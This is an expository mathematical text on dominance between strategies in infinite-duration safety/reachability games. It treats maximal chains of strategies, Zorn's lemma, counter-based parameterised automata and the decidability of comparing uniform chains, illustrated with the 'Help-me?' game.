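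Requiring a mechanism to be bounded can greatly restrict which rules it can implement. Carroll explains that when a rule picks exactly one outcome for each combination of preferences, a bounded mechanism can implement it in undominated strategies only if some mechanism implements it in dominant strategies, which are optimal whatever the others do. The requirement is much less restrictive if players also play a Nash equilibrium. *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms* (1994) gives conditions for implementation in this case, and they hold in virtually all economic environments.

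A mechanism can also be bounded even with infinitely many strategies. Mukherjee, Muto and Ramaekers (2017), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies with Partially Honest Agents*, construct one by endlessly adding new messages that dominate earlier ones that would lead to unwanted outcomes. They show that this mechanism is bounded if the players prefer to be sincere whenever lying doesn't gain them a better outcome.

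Unlike a game's designer, someone who analyses a lift controller usually can't replace an unbounded game with another one, because the game describes a system and its surroundings as they are. Basset and colleagues therefore keep the game and change the standard of rational choice. They look for a best chain of strategies rather than a best strategy.

### Comparing chains

In an increasing chain, each strategy dominates all the earlier ones. The strategies s_0, s_1, s_2, … form such a chain, and a single strategy also counts as one. A chain may continue after infinitely many members. For example, if we change the payoff of l1 to −1, s_ω dominates every s_k and can come after all of them. We number the positions in a chain with ordinals, which begin 0, 1, 2, … and continue with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

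For two chains A and B, Basset and colleagues define:

- B dominates A, written A ⊑ B, if for every strategy σ in A there is a strategy σ′ in B with σ ⪯ σ′;
- A is maximal if every chain B with A ⊑ B also satisfies B ⊑ A.

One chain can therefore dominate another without being better than it. If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A, we call the chains equivalent. If only A ⊑ B holds, B is strictly higher.

In the Help-me? game, the chain s_0, s_2, s_4, … is equivalent to the chain of all s_k, since each s_k lies below a later even-numbered strategy. A finite chain is equivalent to its last member, so s_0, s_1, …, s_7 is equivalent to s_7. No finite chain is equivalent to the infinite one. For example, s_0, s_1, …, s_7 is not, because s_8 does not lie below any of its members.

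The chain of all s_k is maximal. Any chain that dominates it must contain, for each k, some s_j with j ≥ k, because no other strategies are above s_k. It can't also contain s_ω, which is incomparable with every s_k. All its strategies therefore belong to the original chain, which dominates it in return. Up to equivalence, the only other maximal chain consists of s_ω alone.

This standard extends admissibility to chains without a last member. A single strategy is a maximal chain exactly when it is admissible, because a strategy that dominates it would form a strictly higher chain.

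A protagonist can't play a whole chain, however, and has to choose one strategy from it. In the Help-me? game, the maximal chain corresponds to giving the antagonist a large but finite number of chances and then leaving, without fixing the number. Whichever s_k the protagonist chooses, s_(k+1) dominates it. To choose k, they would need information that dominance doesn't use, such as how likely the antagonist is to help. Basset and colleagues leave a closer study of maximal chains as a standard of rationality to future work.

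### When every chain lies below a maximal one

For chains to do what admissible strategies do in win-or-lose games, every chain should be maximal or lie below a maximal one. Basset and colleagues prove that this holds for any countable set of strategies, that is, one we can list as a first, a second, a third and so on.

The proof uses Zorn's lemma, by which every element of an ordered set lies below a maximal element if every chain in the set has an upper bound. Here the elements are themselves chains of strategies, so we need upper bounds for chains of chains, in which each chain of strategies is strictly higher than the ones before.

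The first step is to replace long chains with shorter ones. A part of a chain is cofinal if every member of the chain is at or below some member of that part. For example, the even-numbered strategies are cofinal among the s_k. The cofinality of a chain is the length of its shortest cofinal part. For a countable chain, this is either 1 or ω, the length of an ordinary infinite sequence. If we list the members in any order and let x_n be the highest of the first n, the sequence x_1, x_2, … never goes down and eventually reaches or passes every member. If it stops rising, the chain has a highest member, which is cofinal on its own.

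The next step is to find an upper bound for a sequence of chains A_0, A_1, A_2, …, each higher than the one before. We can write each A_i as a sequence that never goes down, repeating its only member if there is just one. We then build a new chain y_0, y_1, y_2, … by choosing y_n from A_n so that it lies above

- the previous choice, y_(n−1);
- the member at position n of each of the chains A_0, A_1, …, A_n.

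This is possible because each of these finitely many strategies lies below some member of A_n, and the highest of those members lies above all of these strategies. The new chain dominates every A_i because, whenever n is at least as large as both i and j, the member of A_i at position j lies below the member of A_i at position n, which lies below y_n.

The same construction works for any countable chain of chains. If there is a last chain, it is an upper bound. Otherwise, the chain of chains has a cofinal sequence, and an upper bound for this sequence is an upper bound for all the chains.

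The last step shows that no chain of chains can be uncountable if there are only countably many strategies. For each chain A, let X(A) be the set of strategies that lie below some member of A. If B is strictly higher than A, then X(B) contains everything in X(A) and at least one more strategy, because otherwise every member of B would lie below a member of A. Each step up therefore adds a new strategy, so an uncountable chain of chains would need uncountably many strategies.

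Zorn's lemma now applies. We can also think of the argument step by step. We start with any chain, and whenever the current one isn't maximal, we replace it with a strictly higher one. After infinitely many replacements, we continue from an upper bound of all the chains so far. This process can't go on for uncountably many steps, and it can stop only at a maximal chain.

Basset and colleagues also prove, more generally, that an upper bound can be missing only if chains of one infinite cofinality are arranged in a chain of chains with a different infinite cofinality. This can't happen when all the lengths are countable, because the only infinite cofinality is then ω.

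### One extra loop

The Help-me? game has only countably many strategies, so the theorem covers all of them. But there are uncountably many if we add the starting vertex from the section on comparing strategies, where the antagonist can make the token wait for any number of turns. The protagonist can then choose any function f and offer f(n) chances of help after a wait of n turns.

The protagonist may also play s_ω after certain waits, which we write as f(n) = ∞. As in the original game, s_ω is incomparable with every s_k. The strategy for g therefore weakly dominates the strategy for f exactly when f and g are infinite for the same waits and f(n) ≤ g(n) for all others. If f is always finite, so is every g whose strategy weakly dominates the strategy for f, so we can leave out infinite values from here on.

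No sequence of these strategies is a maximal chain. Basset and colleagues show this with a construction they adapted from an answer by the user Deedlit on the website Mathematics Stack Exchange. For an increasing sequence f_0, f_1, f_2, … it amounts to the formula

g_n(k) = f_(n+k)(k) + 1.

To find g_n(k), we go k places further along the sequence, take the number of chances that strategy offers after a wait of k turns, and add one. Since f_(n+k)(k) is at least f_n(k), each g_n lies above f_n. The functions g_0, g_1, g_2, … also form an increasing sequence. But g_0 lies below none of the original functions, because for every m,

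g_0(m) = f_m(m) + 1 > f_m(m).

The new chain is therefore strictly higher than the old one. A single function f isn't maximal either, since f + 1 dominates it. As we will see, every increasing chain in this game is countable, so every chain of these functions is equivalent to a single function or to a sequence, and none is maximal. Since only functions of this kind lie above these chains, no maximal chain lies above them either.

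We can apply the formula repeatedly. The first chain consists of the strategies that offer n chances, however long the wait is. The table shows how the n-th strategy changes with each application, with numbers for n = 1 and a wait of 100 turns.

| Position of the chain | Chances offered after a wait of k turns | For n = 1 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n | 1 |
| 1 | n + k + 1 | 102 |
| 2 | n + 2k + 2 | 203 |
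| j | n + jk + j | 101j + 1 |
| ω | n(k + 1) | 101 |
| ω + 1 | (n + k)(k + 1) + 1 | 10,202 |

The construction of upper bounds above combines the chains at positions 0, 1, 2, … into the chain at position ω. Applying the formula to this chain gives numbers of chances that grow with the square of the wait, and further steps give even faster growth. Any countable collection of earlier chains has an upper bound, and the formula gives a chain strictly above that bound. The process therefore continues through every countable position and produces an uncountable chain of chains.

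Waiting in the extra loop neither helps nor hurts the protagonist once the token moves on, but the loop gives the protagonist something to count, which is enough to remove the maximal chains.

### Why each single chain is still countable

Basset and colleagues also prove that every increasing chain of strategies in a generalised safety/reachability game is countable, even if we allow all strategies. The proof uses the witnesses of non-dominance from the comparison test.

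Let σ₁ and σ₂ be neighbours in an increasing chain, with σ₁ ≺ σ₂. Since σ₁ does not weakly dominate σ₂, there is a history h where they choose different moves and cVal(h, σ₂) > aVal(h, σ₁). Since σ₂ weakly dominates σ₁, h is not a witness in the other direction, and so

aVal(h, σ₁) ≤ cVal(h, σ₁) ≤ aVal(h, σ₂) ≤ cVal(h, σ₂).

The first of these values is less than the last, so at least one of aVal and cVal rises at h when we go from σ₁ to σ₂, and neither falls. They also can't fall at any later strategy in the chain under which h can occur, because an antagonist can always play so that h occurs and then choose the continuation.

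With r possible payoffs, each of the two values can rise at most r − 1 times, so the same history can be the witness for at most 2(r − 1) steps of the chain. A history is a finite sequence of vertices from a finite graph, so there are only countably many histories, and therefore only countably many steps in the chain. In the Help-me? game, r = 3, so each history could be the witness for up to four steps, but h_k is the witness only for the step from s_k to s_(k+1), where the cooperative value rises from 1 to 2.

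This doesn't contradict the uncountable chain of chains, because an individual strategy need not improve when we move to a higher chain. In the table, after a wait of 100 turns, the strategy with n = 1 offers 203 chances at position 2 but only 101 at position ω. The chain at position ω is still higher, because its strategy with n = 3 offers 3(k + 1) chances after a wait of k turns, which is at least the 2k + 3 offered by the n = 1 strategy at position 2. Picking one strategy from each chain therefore doesn't generally produce an increasing chain of strategies.

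Basset and colleagues illustrate the difference with an order unrelated to games. Its elements are pairs (γ, n), where γ is a countable ordinal (a position with only countably many positions before it) and n is a natural number. A pair (γ, n) lies strictly below (δ, m) if γ ≤ δ and n < m. Every step up raises the natural number, so no increasing chain is longer than an ordinary infinite sequence.

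For each countable ordinal γ, the pairs (γ, 0), (γ, 1), (γ, 2), … form a chain, and a larger γ gives a strictly higher chain. These chains therefore form a chain themselves, which is uncountable because there are uncountably many countable ordinals. It has no upper bound, because any single increasing chain contains only countably many pairs. Some countable ordinal is larger than every ordinal in those pairs, and the chain for that ordinal doesn't lie below the single chain.

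### What finite memory gains and loses

Basset and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only finite-memory strategies. For a given game graph, we can list all finite automata in order of size, so there are only countably many such strategies. By the theorem, every increasing chain of finite-memory strategies is either maximal among such chains or lies below a maximal one.

In the game with the extra loop, the restriction to finite memory helps because an automaton with d memory states can be in only d different states after the wait, so it can offer at most d different numbers of chances. If these are all finite and N is the largest, the strategy that offers N chances after every wait weakly dominates the automaton's strategy. The chain at position 0 in the table is therefore maximal among chains of finite-memory strategies. The strategies at position 1 already need unlimited memory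 to count the wait.

The restriction suits the purpose of these games, since a controller has finite memory. It also loses nothing in guaranteed or possible payoffs, because every strategy has a finite-memory counterpart with the same antagonistic and cooperative values. Basset and colleagues add that the counterexample relies on functions that grow arbitrarily fast, which would typically be unwelcome in applications.

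The drawback for dominance is that a chain maximal among finite-memory strategies may stop being maximal once the protagonist can count without limit. For example, the counting strategy offers exactly one chance for each turn the antagonist waited, and no finite-memory strategy weakly dominates it. If a finite-memory strategy never offers more than N chances, an antagonist can wait N + 1 turns and help on visit N + 1, so the counting strategy gets 2 and the finite-memory strategy gets 1. If the finite-memory strategy plays s_ω after some wait, it gets 0 against an antagonist who waits that long and never helps, while the counting strategy gets 1.

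A weaker restriction would allow every strategy that a computer program can execute. There are only countably many programs, so the theorem still provides maximal chains. But in the game with the extra loop, no program can list such a chain of always finite functions, because the formula for g_n would turn that program into one for a strictly higher chain.

Finite memory avoids this obstacle in the example, but the general theorem relies on Zorn's lemma, which proves that a maximal chain exists without constructing one. Basset and colleagues call this "a bad omen" for applications, where an algorithm has to work with the chain.

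## Can one finite machine describe endless improvement?

Zorn's lemma guarantees that maximal chains exist without describing them. In the Help-me? game, however, one sentence describes the chain s_0, s_1, s_2, …: move to v1 some number of times, then leave for l1, with only the number differing between strategies. Basset and colleagues observe that chains can express the instruction to repeat an action a large but finite number of times, which no single strategy can express. Pauly, a co-author, treats this as a single behaviour with a parameter k.

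An ordinary finite automaton can repeat an action exactly five times, or for ever, but it can't leave the number unspecified. Basset and colleagues add this ability with a parameterised automaton, which is a finite automaton with a counter. The parameter is the counter's starting value.

### A counter that only goes down

We call a pair of a vertex and a memory state a position. At some positions the automaton uses the counter and at others it ignores it, so there are three kinds of move:

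- A green move happens when the automaton uses the counter and finds it above zero. The counter then goes down by one.
- A red move happens when the automaton uses the counter and finds it at zero. The counter stays at zero.
- A black move ignores the counter and leaves it unchanged.

A position that uses the counter has one green move and one red move, and the counter alone determines which one the automaton makes. Pauly contrasts this with energy games, where some moves use up a store of energy. When the energy runs out, a player must take the move that uses no energy, but the player may also take it earlier.

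For the Help-me? game, a single memory state is enough. The automaton uses the counter at v0, where the green move leads to v1 and the red move to l1. At v1 the antagonist moves and the counter doesn't change. If the counter starts at 2 and the antagonist never helps, play goes as follows:

| Visit to v0 | Counter on arrival | Colour | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | green | v1 |
| second | 1 | green | v1 |
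| third | 0 | red | l1 |

This is s_2. In general, an automaton that starts at n moves to v1 exactly n times before it leaves, so it carries out s_n. Basset and colleagues draw the automaton with one state, but in their formal definition the memory state alone decides whether it uses the counter. Read literally, the definition requires a second state for v1, so that the counter doesn't also fall at v1.

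The counter also shortens the description of individual strategies. For s_1000000, one or two states and a seven-digit number replace the million states of an ordinary automaton. *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (2025) finds a similar gap in decision processes that have a counter and chance moves. Some strategies for these processes only have to check whether the counter is 1. If the counter has an upper bound r, an ordinary automaton for such a strategy may need r − 1 states, and if it has no bound, a finite automaton may not be enough. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, points out that existing results on the complexity of strategies are closely tied to ordinary automata. Researchers have begun to study other descriptions, such as decision trees, neural networks and programs, but they don't yet have a theory of complexity that is independent of the description.

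The counter shortens descriptions but adds no new strategies. For a fixed starting number n, we can store the counter in the memory, which gives an ordinary automaton with at most n + 1 states for each original one. Pauly explains that the usual counter automata differ because their counters start at 0 and can go up as well as down. In the game with the extra loop, such an automaton could count how many turns the antagonist waits and then offer that many chances of help. A parameterised automaton can't do this because each strategy it describes has finite memory.

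Since the counter never rises, no green move can follow a red one. A history with g green moves and no red move can therefore occur for every starting number n ≥ g. A history with g green moves and at least one red move can occur only for n = g. For example, v0 v1 v0 v1 has two green moves and no red move, so it can occur under s_2 and all later strategies. The history v0 v1 v0 l1 has one green move and one red move, so it can occur only under s_1.

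### Uniform chains

Every parameterised automaton describes a sequence of strategies σ_0, σ_1, σ_2, …, one for each starting number. The sequence is a uniform chain if each strategy weakly dominates the one before. The strategies s_0, s_1, s_2, … form a uniform chain.

Some parameterised automata don't produce a chain. Suppose we swap the red and green moves in the Help-me? automaton, so that it moves to l1 if the counter is above zero and to v1 if the counter is at zero. If the counter starts at 0, the automaton moves to v1 every time, giving the strategy s_ω. If the counter starts at any other number, the automaton leaves at once, giving s_0. The sequence is therefore s_ω, s_0, s_0, …, which isn't a chain because s_0 doesn't weakly dominate s_ω.

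A uniform chain is maximal if it is maximal among all chains of finite-memory strategies, including chains that no parameterised automaton describes. Basset and colleagues prove that if a finite-memory strategy isn't admissible, either an admissible finite-memory strategy or a maximal uniform chain dominates it.

This theorem is the counterpart of Berwanger's theorem for win-or-lose games, but uses a uniform chain wherever no admissible strategy is available. One counter is enough, however many loops the graph contains. The proof builds the parameterised automaton from the automaton of the dominated strategy, so it doesn't need Zorn's lemma.

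### Strategies that go wrong only on a later visit

Improving a strategy by correcting it wherever it fails the test for admissibility can go on forever. In the Help-me? game, for example, each correction only turns s_k into s_(k+1). In the proof, we therefore make only some of the corrections at first.

A visit to a vertex v is good if the strategy's antagonistic value at that moment is aVal(v) and its cooperative value is acVal(v), which means the strategy does as well there as a player who keeps the guarantee can. A strategy is preadmissible if it fails the test at a vertex only after a good visit to that vertex.

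The strategy s_0 isn't preadmissible, because it fails the test on its first visit to v0. But s_k is preadmissible for every k ≥ 1. Its values on the first visit are 1 and 2, which are aVal(v0) and acVal(v0), and it fails only on visit k + 1. Admissible strategies never fail, so they are all preadmissible.

Every finite-memory strategy σ is either preadmissible or dominated by a preadmissible one. If σ is not preadmissible, we construct the dominating strategy by following σ until it fails at a vertex v with no earlier good visit to v. We then switch to the two-state strategy that attains both aVal(v) and acVal(v). As in the proof of the admissibility test, this switch never lowers the payoff and sometimes raises it. It also makes the current visit to v a good one.

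The new strategy may later fail at another vertex that hasn't had a good visit, in which case we switch again. Later switches don't undo earlier good visits, because they never lower the payoff. Each vertex can therefore cause at most one switch in a play, so there are at most as many switches as vertices. An automaton carrying out this procedure needs to remember only which vertices have had a good visit and what it is currently doing, so finite memory is enough. In the Help-me? game, the procedure replaces s_0 with s_1 and stops.

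### Trying again, for ever or for a while

Suppose that a preadmissible strategy σ fails at v in memory state s, after a good visit to v in state s′. Let g = aVal(v). On the good visit, σ guaranteed at least g, and this guarantee still holds because the token has since moved only as σ allows. But a strategy that fails the test at v can't get more than g, so σ now gets exactly g, whatever the antagonist does. It can then fail only because acVal(v) is greater than g. On the good visit, σ had the same guarantee but could also have got more than g.

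The remedy is to act in state s as in state s′, and so try again. The automaton may need extra states to remember which s′ to return to. If the antagonist never lets the attempt succeed, the strategy may repeat it for ever, and the payoff is then 0. The repair therefore depends on g:

- If g ≤ 0, the automaton acts as in s′ every time. Endless play is worth at least as much as the guarantee, so nothing is lost.
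- If g > 0, the automaton uses the counter. The green move acts as in s′, and the red move does what σ did originally, which secures g.

The preprint by Basset and colleagues omits "greater than 0" from the second case, but the published version includes it. Without this condition, the two cases would overlap.

The next table shows both repairs for s_1 on the Help-me? graph. Leaf l2 still has payoff 2, and each interval runs from the antagonistic value to the cooperative value.

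| Payoff of l1 | s_1 on the first visit | s_1 on the second visit | Repair on the second visit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 0 | always try again | s_ω |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 | try again while the counter is above zero | s_1, s_2, s_3, … |

If we start with s_3 in the usual game and let the automaton return to its initial state, each green move begins a new round of three attempts. The result is s_3, s_6, s_9, …, which is equivalent to the chain of all s_k.

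One strategy may also combine endless and limited repetition. In the game with the extra loop, suppose a finite-memory strategy plays s_ω if the antagonist has waited an even number of turns and s_3 if the number is odd. The repair does not change its play after an even number of waits, since s_ω passes the test, and offers 3, 6, 9, … chances after an odd number.

If the repaired automaton never uses its counter, it describes a single strategy, and that strategy is admissible. At every repaired position v, the strategy has a chance of at least acVal(v), which is greater than aVal(v), so it meets the hope condition. At all other positions it still passes the test, because the repairs never lower its payoff.

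If the automaton does use its counter, its strategies σ_0, σ_1, σ_2, … form a chain. Against any antagonist, σ_n and σ_(n+1) make the same moves until σ_n makes its first red move, at a vertex with guaranteed payoff g. From then on, σ_n gets exactly g, whereas σ_(n+1) makes a green move at that vertex and returns to behaviour that guarantees at least g. So σ_(n+1) never does worse. The chain also dominates the original strategy σ, because σ_0 differs from σ only where the automaton repeats an attempt for ever, and there σ gets at most 0.

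### Why a finite automaton can't get ahead of the chain

We still have to show that the chain is maximal among chains of finite-memory strategies. In the Help-me? game, a finite-memory strategy that weakly dominates some s_n must be s_k for some k, so it is already in the chain. In other games, another strategy might use the chances of help differently, but it would also have to stop at some point to protect the positive guarantee, and a finite automaton can't count far enough to stop later than every σ_n.

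Let T be a chain of finite-memory strategies that dominates σ_0, σ_1, σ_2, …, and let τ be a strategy in T. We must find an N for which σ_N weakly dominates τ. We can assume that τ weakly dominates σ_0, because every other member of T lies below one that does. Suppose the automaton for τ has t states and our parameterised automaton uses its counter at m positions. We choose N = mt + 1.

With this choice, the counter of σ_N can't reach zero while τ and σ_N are making the same moves. If it did, σ_N would have made mt + 1 green moves along a history that can also occur under τ. There are only m positions for these moves, so at least one position must have occurred more than t times, and τ must have been in the same memory state at two of these occurrences. An antagonist could then repeat the moves between them for ever, and τ would go round the same loop and get 0.

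Against the same antagonist, σ_0 gets a positive payoff. It makes a red move the first time it uses its counter, and the automaton uses the counter only where the guaranteed payoff is positive. This contradicts the assumption that τ weakly dominates σ_0.

For example, the automaton for s_9 has ten states, and the Help-me? automaton uses its counter at one position, so N = 11. The strategy s_11 weakly dominates s_9, but s_9 itself would have been enough, so the formula gives a safe bound rather than the smallest possible number.

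To finish the proof, let τ′ be a member of T that weakly dominates both τ and σ_N. One exists because σ_N lies below some member of T, and we can take the higher of that member and τ. Let h be any history where τ and σ_N choose different moves. By the comparison test, it is enough to show that, after h, the best payoff of τ is at most the worst payoff of σ_N.

Suppose first that τ′ and σ_N choose different moves at h or earlier. At the first history where they differ, the counter of σ_N is still above zero, so σ_N passes the admissibility test there. Since τ′ weakly dominates σ_N, the proof of that test shows that both strategies get the same fixed payoff from then on. τ can't get more than this payoff, because τ lies below τ′.

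Otherwise, τ′ makes the same move as σ_N at h, while τ makes a different one. Since τ′ weakly dominates τ, the best payoff of τ after h is at most the worst payoff of τ′. We show that the worst payoff of τ′ is no higher than that of σ_N. Consider an antagonist who gives σ_N its worst payoff. If τ′ and σ_N produce the same play, they get the same payoff. If they choose different moves at some later vertex w, then σ_N gets exactly aVal(w) from there, either by the certainty condition or because it has failed the test after a good visit. No strategy can guarantee more than aVal(w) from w, so an antagonist can hold τ′ to that payoff.

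In both cases σ_N weakly dominates τ, so the chain is maximal. The proof requires τ to have finite memory, because a strategy that can count without limit need not repeat a memory state and so need not loop forever.

### Two routes round the loop

The theorem starts from a single strategy. Basset and colleagues use another variant of the Help-me? game to show that it doesn't extend to chains. This variant gives the protagonist two routes, a and b, from v0 to the vertex where the antagonist may help. One of the routes passes through an extra vertex. The rest of the game is unchanged.

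Let p be any infinite sequence of the letters a and b. The strategy p_n goes round the loop n times, using the routes given by the first n letters of p, and then leaves for l1. Each p_n has finite memory. The strategies p_0, p_1, p_2, … form an increasing chain because each gives the antagonist one more chance to help than the one before.

Suppose that two sequences p and q first differ at letter j. If n and m are both at least j, then p_n and q_m take different routes on round j. At that point, both strategies have antagonistic value 1 and cooperative value 2. Each strategy's best payoff is greater than the other's worst payoff, so the two are incomparable. The strategy that takes route a does better against an antagonist who helps only on route a, and the other does better against one who helps only on route b. The chains for p and q are therefore incomparable too.

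Each of these chains is also maximal. A strategy that weakly dominates p_n has to take the same routes for the first n rounds, since any other move would give up a possible 2 without guaranteeing 2. In a chain that dominates all the p_n, every strategy therefore lies below strategies that follow p for arbitrarily many rounds. Neither a strategy that changes routes nor one that follows p for ever can lie below these, so only the p_n themselves are left.

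There are uncountably many infinite sequences of a's and b's, so this game has uncountably many incomparable maximal chains of finite-memory strategies. But there are only countably many parameterised automata, so uniform chains can't account for them all. They account only for the sequences that eventually repeat. As long as the counter is above zero and the antagonist keeps returning the token, the automaton's choice of route depends only on its finite memory, so its memory states, and hence its routes, eventually repeat in a cycle. For example, a parameterised automaton can produce abababab…, but not a sequence in which the blocks of a's keep growing, such as abaabaaab…

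Each strategy in the chain for that last sequence still lies below a maximal uniform chain, as the theorem requires. For instance, the strategy that takes routes a and b and then leaves lies below the chain that repeats "ab" once, twice, three times and so on. So does the next strategy, which takes aba. The one after that takes abaa and lies below a different uniform chain, because abab and abaa differ at the fourth letter. No single uniform chain lies above all the strategies for this sequence.

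## Which comparisons between chains of strategies can be decided?

A uniform chain contains infinitely many strategies, but a single parameterised automaton describes all of them, so an algorithm can take the chain as input. Basset and colleagues ask whether a given parameterised automaton produces a chain, whether a given finite-memory strategy lies below a given uniform chain, and whether one uniform chain lies below another.

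Each question concerns infinitely many pairs of strategies. We can already compare a single pair in polynomial time, and Basset and colleagues show that checking a limited number of pairs is enough to answer each question. Suppose the game graph has g vertices, the parameterised automaton that produces S_0, S_1, S_2, … has s memory states, the one that produces T_0, T_1, T_2, … has t memory states, and the ordinary automaton for the single strategy σ has d states.

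| Question | What the algorithm checks | In the Help-me? game |
|---|---|---|
| Do the S_n form a chain? | S_i ⪯ S_(i+1) for every i from 0 to gs | i from 0 to 4 |
| Does σ lie below the chain of the T_n? | σ ⪯ T_n for n = gt(d + 1) + 1 | n = 9 |
| Does the chain of the S_n lie below that of the T_n? | S_n lies below the chain of the T_n for n = gs(2t + 1) | n = 12 |

The numbers in the last column hold if every automaton has one memory state, as in the drawing of the Help-me? automaton. If the parameterised automata have the second state that the formal definition requires for v1, the numbers become 8, 17 and 40.

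### Does the automaton produce a chain?

The strategies S_0, S_1, S_2, … form a chain if S_n ⪯ S_(n+1) for every n. Checking small values of n is enough, because a failure at a large n implies a failure at a smaller one.

Suppose S_n ⪯ S_(n+1) fails for some n greater than gs. Then there is a witness of non-dominance, a history h where the two strategies choose different moves and the best payoff of S_n exceeds the worst payoff of S_(n+1). Both strategies come from the same automaton, so they make the same moves until one of their counters reaches zero. So h contains at least gs + 1 green moves, the moves that lower the counter. There are only gs pairs of a vertex and a memory state, so two of these green moves lead to the same pair. The part of h between these two visits is a loop with k green moves, where 1 ≤ k ≤ gs.

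We cut this loop out of h and start both counters k lower. At the end of the shortened history, both automata have the same memory states and counter values as at the end of h. They can therefore continue in the same ways, and with the same payoffs because payoffs are prefix-independent. So the shortened history is a witness that S_(n−k) ⪯ S_(n−k+1) fails too. If n − k is still greater than gs, we can repeat the argument.

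We can also repeat the loop instead of cutting it out, which gives failures at n + k, n + 2k, n + 3k and so on. The same argument works for any two starting numbers greater than gs, even if they aren't consecutive.

For the Help-me? game, the algorithm makes five comparisons, from s_0 with s_1 up to s_4 with s_5. All of them succeed, so the whole infinite sequence is a chain. Two comparisons would be enough here because the automaton uses its counter only at v0. Every green move therefore leads to the same pair, and we can always find a loop with k = 1, so any failure would already appear at n = 0 or n = 1.

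The test has to include i = 0, although both the preprint and the version that Basset and colleagues published in 2018 start the range at i = 1. In the Help-me? automaton with its red and green moves swapped, the sequence s_ω, s_0, s_0, … fails only at i = 0, so a test from 1 to 4 would wrongly accept it as a chain. The proof can't move a failure down to 0, because k is at most gs and n is greater than gs, but it works unchanged for a range that starts at 0.

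### Chains that must rise at every step

A uniform chain may contain the same strategy several times. For example, if a one-state automaton for the Help-me? game uses its counter at v1 as well as at v0, each round trip lowers the counter by two. The automaton then produces the chain s_0, s_1, s_1, s_2, s_2, …, which is weakly increasing but not increasing.

The preprint gives a test for whether every strategy dominates the one before. The test checks all i up to gs + (gs)!, which is 4 + 24 = 28 for the Help-me? game. This bound exceeds two quintillion when gs = 20, and because it grows so fast, the test doesn't run in polynomial time. The published version omits the test.

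The factorial appears because we now have to show that a success at one n recurs at larger n. S_(n+1) is better than S_n against some antagonist exactly when S_(n+1) ⪯ S_n fails. If this happens at some n greater than gs, repeating a loop shows that it also happens at n + k, n + 2k and so on, where we know only that k is at most gs. Going up by (gs)! always works, because every possible k divides it. The least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to gs would also work, but it still grows exponentially.

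The first repetition can come very late. Suppose the antagonist first chooses one of four routes to v0, labelled 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the protagonist can also detour from v0 to an extra vertex and straight back. The automaton remembers the route and uses its counter at every visit to v0. While the counter is above zero, the automaton moves to v1, except that on route p it makes the detour every p-th time. When the counter reaches zero, the automaton leaves for l1.

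Starting at n + 1 instead of n adds one green move. On route p, this gives the antagonist another chance to help unless p divides n + 1. So S_(n+1) dominates S_n unless 2, 3, 5 and 7 all divide n + 1. The first step without an improvement is therefore from S_209 to S_210, although the automaton needs only a few dozen memory states. With more prime numbers, the index of the first such step grows much faster than the automaton, so checking a polynomial number of steps from the start can't be enough.

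Allowing repeated strategies in a chain makes little difference when comparing chains. Removing the repeats from a weakly increasing chain leaves a chain equivalent to the original under the definition of dominance between chains.

### Does a strategy lie below a chain?

A strategy σ lies below the chain of the T_n if σ ⪯ T_n for at least one n. Every later strategy in the chain then also weakly dominates σ, so it is enough to compare σ with one strategy far enough along the chain.

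How far along the chain the comparison must go depends on σ. In the Help-me? game, s_100 lies below the chain of all s_k but not below s_99. The number n = gt(d + 1) + 1 grows with d, the number of states an ordinary automaton for σ needs. For s_100, d is 101, so n is 4 × 102 + 1 = 409. Comparing s_100 with itself would have been enough, but this isn't known in advance.

To see why this n is always large enough, suppose that σ ⪯ T_n fails. We show that σ ⪯ T_m then also fails for infinitely many m > n. It must therefore fail for every m > n, because if it held for one m, it would hold for all larger ones.

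Let h be a witness of non-dominance, and let ρ be a continuation that gives T_n its worst payoff after h. We count the green moves that T_n makes during h and ρ together.

- If there are fewer than n, the counter never reaches zero. The same play is then possible under every later T_j, so h is a witness against all of them.
- If there are n, then either h contains more than gtd green moves or ρ contains more than gt, because n = gtd + gt + 1.

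If h contains more than gtd green moves, two of them lead to the same vertex, the same memory state of σ and the same memory state of the parameterised automaton. Repeating the loop between them gives longer histories under which σ can still get the same payoffs, while the parameterised automaton needs a higher starting number. If ρ contains more than gt green moves, we can ignore σ because the strategies have already separated, so we repeat a loop between two green moves that lead to the same vertex and memory state. In both cases, the failure recurs at infinitely many starting numbers.

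For s_ω, the automaton has one state and n is 9. Since s_9 doesn't weakly dominate s_ω, the algorithm answers that s_ω doesn't lie below the chain.

### Does one chain lie below another?

For the chain of the S_n to lie below the chain of the T_n, every S_n must lie below some T_j, and a larger n may need a larger j. Basset and colleagues show that checking one strategy, S_n with n = gs(2t + 1), is enough. If it lies below some T_j, so do all earlier members of the first chain, but we still have to show that the later ones do too.

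Suppose there is a later member S_k for which S_k ⪯ T_j fails for every j, and take the first such member. We may then choose j as large as we like. Let h be a witness to this failure for such a j, and let ρ be a continuation that gives S_k its best payoff after h. If S_k makes fewer than k green moves during h and ρ, its counter never reaches zero. The same play is then possible under S_(k−1), so S_(k−1) ⪯ T_j fails as well.

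Otherwise S_k makes k green moves, which is more than 2gst + gs. If more than gs of them are in ρ, we can cut a loop out of ρ and get the same payoff with a lower starting number. If more than 2gst are in h, some combination of a vertex and both memory states occurs three times, which gives two loops. Cutting out either loop lowers the starting number for the S automaton, but it may also lower the one for the T automaton. Since the T automaton makes at most j green moves, at least one of the loops contains at most j/2 of them. If we cut out that loop, the T automaton still starts at j/2 or more.

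In every case, a member of the first chain before S_k fails against a T strategy that is still far along the second chain. If j is at least twice the number that the one-strategy test requires for S_k, this failure proves that the earlier member doesn't lie below the second chain. This contradicts the choice of S_k as the first such member.

With one-state automata in the Help-me? game, the algorithm must check whether S_12 lies below the second chain. An ordinary automaton for S_12 has at most 13 states, one for each counter value from 0 to 12. The test for a single strategy then requires n = 4 × (13 + 1) + 1 = 57, so comparing S_12 with T_57 answers the whole question.

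| First chain | Second chain | S_12 and T_57 | Does the first lie below the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_0, s_1, s_2, … | s_0, s_1, s_1, s_2, s_2, … | s_12 and s_29 | yes |
| s_0, s_1, s_1, s_2, s_2, … | s_0, s_1, s_2, … | s_6 and s_57 | yes |
| s_0, s_1, s_2, … | s_ω, s_ω, s_ω, … | s_12 and s_ω | no |
| s_ω, s_ω, s_ω, … | s_0, s_1, s_2, … | s_ω and s_57 | no |

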